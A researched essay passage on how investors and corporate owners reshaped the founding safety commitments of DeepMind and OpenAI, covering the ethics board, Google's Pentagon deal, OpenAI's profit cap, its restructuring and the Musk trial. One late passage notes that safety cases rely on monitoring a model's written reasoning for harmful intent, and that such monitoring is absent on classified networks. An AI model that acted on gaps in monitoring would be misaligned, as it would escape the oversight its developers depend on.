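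DeepMind's early investors arguably also strengthened its bargaining position. It would have had no bargaining power in 2013 without the people who funded it in 2010, when it had only a plan. They let it stay in London and do research for three years without pushing it to develop a product, and the founders kept control. The startups that Hellmann and Puri studied often lost their founders after taking venture capital, and an outside chief executive at DeepMind might well have accepted Facebook's offer. Unlike most investors, Tallinn also promised to support founders who turned down profitable work for moral reasons, and having a director's backing could help them bargain harder.

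But most of these benefits came from Thiel's money, and Thiel wanted faster technology. He helped by funding pure research and leaving the founders in charge, which an investor could do without worrying about safety. Musk and Tallinn arrived later with small stakes. Tallinn told The Guardian that he "wasn't privy to the details of the negotiations", so he probably had little to do with writing the terms. His presence may have encouraged the founders, but there is no direct evidence for that.

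The investors' larger failure, if it was one, was that they did not offer the founders an alternative to selling. The LessWrong reviewer points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent laboratory could raise enough money, though with difficulty. But both took large sums from technology giants, including Microsoft and Google, so their independence was only partial. Vicarious is a closer comparison because it raised money in the same years from some of the same investors, including Musk, Tallinn and Founders Fund. It stayed independent until 2022 with far less money than DeepMind came to spend, and then sold itself to Google's parent company.

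Musk's plan would also have put DeepMind under an owner, though one who feared AI more than Page did and had much less money to spend on it. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015. Tallinn kept investing in AI laboratories for longer, but by 2023 he had decided the strategy had failed. He told Semafor that people at these companies worried about AI in private but avoided public steps to address the problem.

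DeepMind's history fits the venture capital timetable very well. Founders Fund exited in less than four years, while AGI was still far off, because a large corporation was willing to pay for the possibility of it. The history fits Aguirre's account of mission drift less well. DeepMind's only known commitment before the sale was the pact with Vicarious, whose terms are still secret, and its promises became firmer at the sale because founders have the most bargaining power just before they sign. After that, Google owned the laboratory and paid its bills, and the founders had to rely on the contract and on Google's wish to retain them.

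## Did DeepMind's safety terms survive inside Google?

Most of DeepMind's safety terms did not survive inside Google. The ethics board seems to have met once, DeepMind lost its separate status in 2023, and in 2026 Google agreed to let the American military use its AI for any lawful purpose. From January 2014, Google was in effect DeepMind's only investor and had full control. Google did not need to sell its stake, and DeepMind never had to raise money again. If safety commitments weaken mainly because companies need new money, DeepMind's should have lasted unusually well.

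### One meeting at SpaceX

Musk hosted the ethics board's only known meeting at SpaceX in August 2015. According to Metz and colleagues, Suleyman warned in a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming" that people who lost their jobs to AI would blame Google. The Google executives thought he was exaggerating, and Page argued that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. Nobody seems to have asked the board to approve or stop anything.

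That December, Musk and others announced OpenAI, which meant Google had been discussing its plans with a future competitor. This explains why Google would not want Musk at a second meeting, but the company could have replaced him. Google had never published the list of members, so outsiders could not ask them why they had stopped meeting.

The board also had little to do. It reportedly had power over any AGI that DeepMind created, but in 2015 DeepMind was teaching programs to play games. Because the board's main power would begin at some unknown future date, it could lapse without anyone noticing that a promise had been broken.

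### Project Mario

The founders then tried to change who controlled DeepMind, an effort Mallaby describes in *The Infinity Machine* under the name Project Mario. One proposal was for a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Neither side could have won a disputed vote without at least two of the independents, so it would have mattered a great deal who chose them.

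In 2016 the talks produced a term sheet, a short document that outlines a deal before lawyers write the contract. Term sheets are usually not binding, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected to the plan, arguing that AI was central to Google's products.

The objection was reasonable for someone in his job, because Google was putting neural networks into search and translation, and a half-independent DeepMind might have declined to help. DeepMind's success also weakened the founders' case. In March 2016 their program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, and Google had less reason to loosen its control as DeepMind looked more valuable.

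The founders began looking for money elsewhere. They planned to raise $5 billion for a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form common among charities. Such a company has members who promise to pay a small sum if it fails, but no shareholders, so its funders would have had no shares to sell and no reason to press for an exit. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early donor to OpenAI, pledged $1 billion.

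Even the full $5 billion might not have lasted long. It would have covered almost fourteen years of losses at DeepMind's 2017 rate of £282 million (then about $360 million), but the annual loss had grown fivefold in two years, and nobody knew how much computing power the work would eventually need.

Google owned DeepMind, so Hoffman could buy only what Google agreed to sell. The founders could resign, but they had no legal right to take the laboratory's code or staff with them. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to release DeepMind, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on Mallaby's book. The founders could have refused to sell in 2013, but after the sale they no longer had such strong leverage over Google.

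In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks on DeepMind's autonomy, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), citing the same report, notes that an ethics board would review DeepMind's work, but Google executives would fill most of its seats. The founders had asked for a board on which Alphabet would hold a third of the votes.

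### What Hassabis concluded

This experience left Hassabis distrustful of boards. He now doubts that one would act well "when it came to the crunch", and thinks it is better to build trust with Google's leaders and keep a say in decisions. The quotation comes from *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), an essay by a research scientist who resigned over Google's military work.

Hassabis's own experience gives some support to his view. The board that met at SpaceX had famous members and, supposedly, a strong contract, but it achieved nothing. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive and did so in 2023, but it had to take him back within days.

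Turner replies that an executive with a say in decisions faces the same pressure as a board would, but with less openness and worse incentives. The executive owns shares, likes his colleagues and thinks of himself as part of the company. Turner also points out that Hassabis settled on trust only after Pichai had refused him a more independent structure. Hassabis's conclusion could still be right, but it was convenient for someone who had decided to stay.

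Hassabis still supports some outside oversight. In 2026 he called for a standards body within the US government to govern the companies that build the most advanced models, according to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*. He based the proposal on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body could bind Google's rivals as well as Google, which no board inside DeepMind could have done.

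### The merger with Google Brain

For its first nine years under Google, DeepMind kept its own leadership and much of its own research agenda. Google had a second AI laboratory, Google Brain, based in California and closer to its products. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Google combined the two as Google DeepMind to "significantly accelerate" progress. *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind.

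Hassabis had failed to take DeepMind out of Google, but he personally gained influence because he ran the combined laboratory, which put him in charge of most of Google's AI research. However, the laboratory now had to build Gemini, the family of models that Google puts into its products and sells to other organisations, so Pichai's 2016 objection now described DeepMind's everyday work.

The merger also made the 2014 terms hard to apply. A ban on military use of DeepMind's technology was clear enough while DeepMind was a separate laboratory in London. Once its researchers and Brain's were both building Gemini, Google would have had to extend the ban to its main AI product, drop it, or determine which parts of Gemini came from DeepMind.

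In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He said he wanted time for the big picture. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the daily work and reports to Pichai, and Hassabis no longer manages the people who build Gemini. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) connects the change with Google's struggle to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, and also mentions staff protests and the loss of several leading researchers.

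### How the military ban ended

The ban on military use lasted longest, at least on paper. Its first serious test involved another part of Google, which had a Pentagon contract, Project Maven, to analyse drone footage with AI. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the project, and several resigned. Google abandoned it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, and published AI Principles that listed applications it would not pursue. Turner adds that Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion military contract that year.

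DeepMind and its three founders went further in 2018 and signed a pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had helped start. They promised not to take part in or support the development, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack people without human control.

Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. In their place it promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Hassabis and another executive signed the blog post explaining the change. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments should work together to make that happen.

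Hassabis has since told staff that the principles have not changed. Claw Times, relaying a Business Insider report from March 2026, describes a meeting that January at which he said he was "very comfortable" with Google's approach to defence work. Another executive explained that Google's test was whether the benefits of a contract substantially exceeded its risks. Turner objects that this is not a principle, because a principle should settle the matter before anyone has a contract to sign. He seems right, since the new test, unlike the 2018 list, rules out nothing in advance.

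The next test came within weeks. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. On 27 April 2026, Google signed a deal to allow its AI in classified military work. Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google confirmed it had amended its Pentagon contract.

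Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) summarises the known terms, which come from a report in The Information. The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Both sides agree that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto a lawful decision. Google told Reuters that it still held to those two limits, and the Pentagon has said it has no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement.

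| Rule | What it restricted | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase terms, 2014 | All military use of DeepMind's technology | Perhaps the founders, under a secret contract |
| AI Principles, 2018 | Weapons meant to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms, across Google | Google's management |
| AI Principles, 2025 | No listed applications | Google's management |
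| Pentagon contract, 2026 | Two uses that "should not" happen | The government, since Google has no veto |

Outsiders cannot tell whether Google broke its 2014 contract. The ban may have had an end date, or the founders may have agreed to waive it. By 2026 Suleyman was running Microsoft's consumer AI business, while Hassabis and Legg were senior employees at Google and would have had to accuse their own employer. The investors who sold their shares in 2014 had been paid and had no obvious standing to complain.

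### Could someone inside Google have stopped the deal?

Turner used his own holiday to write a 25-page proposal for a seven-person review body. Two of its members would have come from Google's cloud business, which sells to the military. The body would have given private advice on contracts and could have delayed a contract by at most ten days. If Pichai overruled it, Google's AI staff would have learned of this in a yearly report.

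This was far weaker than anything the founders had asked for in Project Mario. Hassabis replied to Turner's message, telling him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They passed him to junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said he would hear nothing for months. Google signed before anyone had given him an assessment.

Turner lost this argument and then left, so he has reason to describe the other side unkindly, and he could not know what Hassabis said to Pichai in private. He does report, against his own case, that Google withdrew from bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, which suggests that its internal process can stop some projects. He answers that a review can only cover uses Google knows about, and that the government does not have to tell Google what it does with Gemini on a classified network.

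Fortune's *DeepMind* reports that more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work, and that DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise in May. In October Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had worked on routing power through electricity grids, resigned over the military contracts and urged her colleagues to "stay human" (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). The following month two unions asked a British government body to let about 1,000 staff hold a formal ballot. DeepMind's spokesman said the company had acted in good faith throughout (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). So far none of this has changed the contract.

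### The Frontier Safety Framework

In place of the 2014 terms, Google DeepMind now has mainly its own policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, which it first published in May 2024. The framework names abilities that could make a model very dangerous, such as seriously helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. Google tests its models for signs of these abilities. If a model comes close to having one, the company is supposed to protect it better against theft and add safeguards before releasing it.

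The framework improves on the ethics board in some ways. Anyone can read it, and it deals with models that exist, while the board's powers were secret and concerned a machine nobody had built. But Google writes the thresholds, runs the tests, decides whether the safeguards are good enough and can revise the framework at any time. The founders had wanted people outside Google's management to make the final decisions on these questions.

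The old agreement Hodson described may still matter, since nobody has reported that Google cancelled it. Hassabis wrote in his August 2026 memo, quoted by Axios, that AGI felt "close at hand". If he is right, the agreement's clause on AGI could soon apply for the first time, but there is no sign of a working board to use it.

### Did Google's money help safety anyway?

The case against Google as an owner is fairly direct. Its executives rejected the founders' plan for shared control, ended the talks, merged the laboratory into the product business and removed the ban on weapons. Unlike the managers at Pantry Mate, nobody at DeepMind had to guess what the owner wanted, because the founders asked for specific protections and Google refused them.

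Profit explains Pichai's objection to Project Mario and the rush to merge with Brain better than it explains the Pentagon deal. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI companies were worth at most $200 million each, less than 0.1% of Alphabet's yearly revenue. Google probably cared more about its wider relations with the government, and it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

That comparison weakens the idea that secure funding protects commitments. Anthropic kept its limits even though it depended on outside investors and risked losing important customers. Google could easily have afforded to refuse but did not. Two companies can't settle the question, and Google had far more government business to protect, but a rich parent company clearly isn't enough to protect safety commitments.

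Axios gives a more favourable account of Google's ownership, in which Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists do long-term research without worrying much about revenue. That research included AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for which Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize. When an interviewer asked him in early 2026 about pressure to earn money from advertising, he said he felt no need for "knee-jerk decisions". OpenAI, which expected to lose $14 billion that year, was already testing advertisements.

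Google's money also paid for safety research. DeepMind has employed safety researchers for about a decade, Turner among them, and they never had to persuade a venture fund that their work would raise the share price. An independent DeepMind would have had to pay them from Hoffman's billion and whatever else it could raise. Such jobs can be at risk when cash runs short, as the example of Pantry Mate's head of sustainability shows.

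This second account is plausible but harder to support. Google does not publish what it spends on safety research, so outsiders cannot tell whether that spending has grown faster or slower than the rest of the laboratory. DeepMind also faced pressure to move quickly, even though it did not have to raise money. In his memo on the August 2026 changes, Pichai told staff that "we have to accelerate all this work", and Kavukcuoglu promised "absolute intention and velocity". Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to found a company that he said might make decisions that were not in its purely financial interest.

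On balance, the evidence that Google's ownership defeated the safety commitments is stronger, because it consists of decisions Google is known to have made. Google was willing to pay for safety research, which did not restrict what it could do, but would not let anyone else stop it from using or selling what DeepMind built.

The research may also be worth less without that power. Turner argues that any credible safety case for a Gemini model would rely heavily on trained people reading the reasoning the model writes out before it acts, because any harmful intent might show up there. He writes that Google's safety researchers could not read that reasoning on a classified military network, and that he knows of no plan for anyone else to do so.

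## What did investors' money do to OpenAI's founding commitments?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to work without needing a financial return. It gave up that promise in stages because it wanted far more computing power than donors would pay for, and investors attached conditions to the larger sums they offered. Documents link several of these changes to investors, but no known document links investors to the weakening of OpenAI's safety commitment to stop competing with a safer rival.

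### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's founders included Musk; Sam Altman, who ran the startup programme Y Combinator; Greg Brockman, a former executive at the payments company Stripe; and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher on neural networks. OpenAI (2015) announced that its work would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and would build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. The founders thought researchers without financial obligations could concentrate better on doing good, though neither statement is a safety commitment.

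In the original press release, reprinted by Conn (2015) in *OpenAI Announced*, OpenAI also said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words. The copy now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". The change may only be a correction of awkward English.

The founders discussed a firmer rule in private. Three weeks before the announcement, Altman emailed Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, and that the researchers' contracts would mention this rule. OpenAI (2024) published the email in response to a lawsuit by Musk. The email shows what Altman planned, but not what the final bylaws contained.

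In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said that its primary duty was to humanity and that it would minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. In the Charter's strongest clause, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Nobody outside OpenAI had the job of deciding when the condition had been met, and the same was true of Vicarious's similar promise in 2020.

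### A billion dollars that mostly never came

In 2015, OpenAI announced that Musk, Altman, Thiel, Hoffman, Amazon's cloud business and others had committed $1 billion. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk told them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", and offered to cover whatever the others did not provide.

The nonprofit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, a total of around $135 million, or about a seventh of the pledge. OpenAI released these figures while defending itself against Musk, so it had a reason to emphasise how little he gave, but an estimate from his side of the case was similar, at $38 million to $44 million.

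In November 2017 Musk complained that he was supplying 70% of the cash and that people named on the website had contributed nothing. Brockman recorded this in private notes, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). When Musk withheld his money during an argument over who should control OpenAI, Hoffman had to help pay salaries. OpenAI had no shareholders at the time, but one donor could still put it in serious financial difficulty.

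### Why the founders gave up on donations

In 2017 OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and the program kept improving as engineers gave it more computing power. Sutskever explained in a July email why this would become expensive. He argued that researchers lose track of a problem if an experiment takes too long, so breakthroughs had come from models that trained in seven to ten days. A laboratory needs more chips to train a larger model in the same time.

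OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, and wanted 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. He expected OpenAI's hardware spending to grow exponentially, and thought the company could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware.

Rich donors could easily have covered OpenAI's costs for 2018. Brockman wrote in his notes that it would need no more than $150 million that year and that, for the moment, extra dollars "wouldn't make us move faster". The founders were worried about later years, when they would need $10 billion, more than 70 times what the nonprofit ever raised. Musk told them that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw that figure.

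By then the founders had already tried to create a company that could sell shares. Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. In a September 2017 email, Brockman and Sutskever refused because they feared that he would end up with sole control of AGI. They also admitted that they should have objected sooner. They had let "the idea of financial return" within two or three years influence their decisions, and had assumed that their own shares would be good enough. No outside investor had bought shares yet, so the temptation came from the shares the founders hoped to own.

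After the talks collapsed, the founders considered donations again. *OpenAI email archives*, a collection taken mostly from court documents, includes a report to Musk from Shivon Zilis, his link to OpenAI. She wrote that Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Altman also told her that "Holden", presumably the GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who was already on OpenAI's board, disliked the for-profit plan and might give more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Altman suggested a figure of $100 million, but nobody had firmly promised it. This donor was pressing OpenAI to remain a nonprofit, but with too little money to settle the matter.

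In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the people he had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. OpenAI also considered selling a cryptocurrency token, but members of its safety team raised concerns and Musk refused to support the idea.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company, Tesla, gave an early warning about investors that month. He wrote in an email in *OpenAI email archives* that a for-profit OpenAI would probably attract a lot of money, but that investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". He recommended attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would have given it a corporate parent, as DeepMind had. Musk agreed, but the others did not want to work for Tesla, and Musk left the board in February.

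The founders were probably right that donations could not pay for their plans. In 2019 Altman said OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably" (Vanian, 2019). But OpenAI needed that much because its founders had decided to compete with Google. The Charter said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The Singularity Institute, which gave up trying to build AGI, has been funded by donations for more than 25 years.

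### How the profit cap worked

In March 2018 Altman was designing a share that would return at most 50 times the investment. Four or five large companies were interested and, Zilis wrote, seemed willing "just for access reasons". About a week later Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter. OpenAI therefore made its strictest promise while it was preparing to take investors' money, although on Aguirre's account promises should weaken around then. The founders may have wanted the promise in place before the investors arrived.

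OpenAI announced OpenAI LP in March 2019 as a capped-profit company, in which investors' returns stopped at a fixed multiple of their investment and the rest went to the nonprofit. It set the cap for first-round investors at 100 times their money (OpenAI, 2019). Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits would otherwise have been $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

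A hundredfold cap would rarely limit what investors received. Reaching it in ten years would take a return of 58% a year. Even DeepMind's early investors, with their 51-fold return, would have kept all of it under OpenAI's terms. The founders presented the cap as a protection in case AGI produced enormous wealth, and only then would it have transferred much to the nonprofit.

Other terms restricted investors more directly. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of the directors could own stakes in it. Directors with stakes could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that OpenAI also advised investors to view their money "in the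 spirit of a donation". Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the shares if safety required it, though there is no sign that the board ever tried.

The announcement changed slightly before publication. In a draft that Altman sent Musk, OpenAI said that it had not managed to raise enough as a nonprofit, and that it had feared an ordinary for-profit company would mean "giving up our mission". In the published version, OpenAI said only that no existing legal structure struck the right balance. It also left out a remark that it was open to earning money from licences before it built AGI, something it agreed to do four months later.

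### What Microsoft got for its money

Microsoft first offered OpenAI computing power in 2016 and wanted OpenAI to promote Microsoft's products in return. Musk objected, and Microsoft dropped the demand. OpenAI could reject terms like these while its computing bills were small.

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Brockman wrote in the announcement (OpenAI, 2019) that the obvious way to cover OpenAI's costs was to build a product, but that this "would mean changing our focus", so OpenAI would license its technology instead. He told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft owned a significant minority stake and was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board, which it had not taken up. Some of the $1 billion would go back to Microsoft as payment for computing.

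The 2019 announcement said that OpenAI would work exclusively on new technology and hoped to decide how to make a return only after it had built safe AGI. But over the next few years OpenAI became a product company. It gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its language model GPT-3 in 2020 and released ChatGPT in 2022. Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026).

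Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left around the end of 2020 with several colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. Outsiders have often blamed the Microsoft deal for their departure. Amodei denied this in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, pointing out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3. He said he wanted to pursue his own idea of how to build AI safely, with people he trusted. Whatever the reason, OpenAI lost some of the people who cared most about safety just as its commercial business was starting.

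Later investors had tighter caps than the first ones. Altman said in 2021 that the limit was in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, an online post that collects statements about the terms. In a January 2023 memo, Microsoft's president told its board to expect $92 billion from $13 billion of investment, about seven times as much. GeekWire reports that a footnote in the memo showed the figure rising by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would roughly double within four years, so the limit would do little to restrict an investor who could wait.

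In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the cap on investors' returns as a safety measure, meant to remove the incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. It did not mention that the cap for OpenAI's largest investor might rise every year.

OpenAI had also promised that licences for AGI would benefit the nonprofit and humanity rather than investors. But *Pathways to AGI* cites leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on a definition of AGI that required $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, a machine could outperform people at most work and still not count as AGI until OpenAI had made enough money from it. The two companies' agreement of October 2025 went further by giving Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI.

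### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors had no vote on the decision, as the founders had intended in 2019, and Microsoft had no seat on the board.

Microsoft could still offer everyone another job. By the next day its lawyers had drawn up papers for a new company to house Altman's team, California Insider reports from the later trial. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had offered to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others over, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026). He denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. He also said he had feared the employees would leave together, which would have been bad for OpenAI "and obviously bad for Microsoft", The American Bazaar reports.

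Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. They had their own reasons, including the shares many of them held, but Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat much easier to carry out. Although the board had the power to dismiss Altman, it could not run a laboratory without researchers. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Microsoft then influenced who replaced them. Nadella objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their links to Google and Amazon. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. Nadella said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Legally it could have, but Microsoft supplied the computers OpenAI ran on, and the board was unlikely to start a new dispute so soon after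 losing one.

Altman's dismissal was not clearly about safety. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused their decision. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said they had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. But OpenAI's other promises depended on the board's power over the chief executive, and an investor had helped to reverse the most important use of that power.

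### Investors' conditions in 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. According to news reports at the time, the investors could ask for their money back unless OpenAI restructured and removed the cap on their returns within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but said the total could fall to $20 billion unless OpenAI restructured by the end of the year.

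These conditions are the strongest evidence of investor pressure in OpenAI's history, because they show both the change investors wanted and what OpenAI would lose by refusing. OpenAI gave much the same account in December 2024, saying that investors were willing to support it but, for such large sums, needed ordinary shares and a less unusual structure.

OpenAI first planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation and give the nonprofit a large stake without control. Former employees and charities objected. OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, because they supervise charities in their states. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Investors still got the cap on their returns removed.

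In October 2025, OpenAI completed the recapitalisation, which changed who owns the company. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation can get more shares if OpenAI's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

The Foundation is probably better off under this arrangement if OpenAI does moderately well, because under the old one it might have received little until investors had reached their caps. But if OpenAI built AGI and became worth $10 trillion, a 26% stake would be worth $2.6 trillion before any extra shares, and other shareholders would own the remaining $7.4 trillion. The 2019 structure would have given the nonprofit everything above the caps. The cap existed for this case. In 2019 OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would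 create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and employees.

The attorneys general also set conditions on safety. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation can require extra precautions or halt a model's release, even if the model has passed OpenAI's own tests. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can observe its board meetings.

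These terms resemble the rule Altman described to Musk in 2015, except that public officials can now cite a written agreement. Investors accepted the terms in return for ordinary shares. As in the sale of DeepMind, a company won or kept safety terms when someone wanted it to sign a deal, though here the officials insisted on them.

### What did the Musk trial show?

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024 and accused them of betraying the charity he had funded. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk's lawyers produced much of the evidence about Microsoft described above.

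Nadella defended the investments as a great risk that nobody else would take. He called the decision a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers. In a 2022 email, he had worried that Microsoft would become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft, recalling how IBM had let Microsoft, then a small software supplier, outgrow it. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) quotes him as saying the investments "worked out well because we took the risk". Microsoft had also collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship.

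Under cross-examination, Nadella said he was not aware of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, or of any grants it had made or research it had produced. This casts doubt on the claim that the nonprofit was in charge, since it would have been supervising one of the world's most valuable companies without its own staff. But its directors had shown in 2023 that they could act.

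These exhibits show that Microsoft wanted a large return, access to the technology and a board without ties to its competitors. It could pursue all three without having any opinion on how OpenAI tested its models, and none of the exhibits shows it asking OpenAI to weaken a particular safety rule.

OpenAI argued in its defence that Musk had agreed to a for-profit company in 2017 and objected only to not controlling it. The emails largely support this. OpenAI also argued that a traditional nonprofit could not have raised enough money for advanced AI, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). OpenAI adds that its Foundation is on track to become the best-resourced nonprofit in history, and that free access to ChatGPT is a way of sharing the benefits of AI.

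Under this explanation, the need for money did change OpenAI's structure, but the mission gained from it. That could be true of the money available for charity, because $130 billion is nearly a thousand times what donors gave. It is harder to apply to safety. The 2015 promise was meant to free researchers from financial pressure, and a large charitable foundation does not remove that pressure from people who work at a company with impatient shareholders.

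On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of discussion, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They did not decide who was right about the mission. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, according to Michigan Public (2026).

The legal question was when the alleged harm occurred. OpenAI argued that it occurred before the cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim, according to The American Bazaar. Musk testified that he did not conclude OpenAI was abandoning its mission until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. But OpenAI had sent him its 2019 announcement in advance, and Nadella said Musk had not contacted him to object to any of the major deals.

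Musk said he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. Because the verdict was about timing, it gives no guidance on whether a nonprofit may sell investors so much of what it once promised to everyone.

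### Which promises survived?

| Commitment | What became of it | Does a document tie the change to investors? |
|---|---|---|
| No need for financial return (2015) | Dropped in practice in 2019 | Yes, OpenAI said it needed investors' capital |
| Value for everyone rather than shareholders (2015) | Changed, with 26% of the company now owned by the Foundation | Yes, the 2024 and 2025 funding depended on restructuring |
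| Board consent before releasing dangerous technology (planned in 2015) | Kept in a new form, through the Foundation's safety committee | No, the attorneys general set the present terms |
| Stopping to assist a safer rival (2018) | Absent from OpenAI's 2026 principles, though the Charter stayed online | No |
| A cap on investors' returns (2019) | Dropped in 2025 | Yes, the 2024 investors made it a condition |
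| No AGI licences for investors (2019) | Dropped for Microsoft in 2025 | Yes, in its agreement with OpenAI |
| The Charter ahead of investors' stakes (2019) | Changed, with an absolute priority for the mission only on safety and security | Partly, since investors wanted ordinary shares |

OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. American nonprofits describe their mission in a yearly tax filing, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the filings for 2016 to 2024. The 2022 version said that OpenAI wanted to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". The 2024 version says only that its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

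*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the removal of "safely" with the restructuring. The timing fits, but no known document gives the reason. The new mission statement is also almost identical to the mission in the 2018 Charter, which nobody took as a retreat from safety. But every earlier filing mentioned safe AI, and the new one doesn't.

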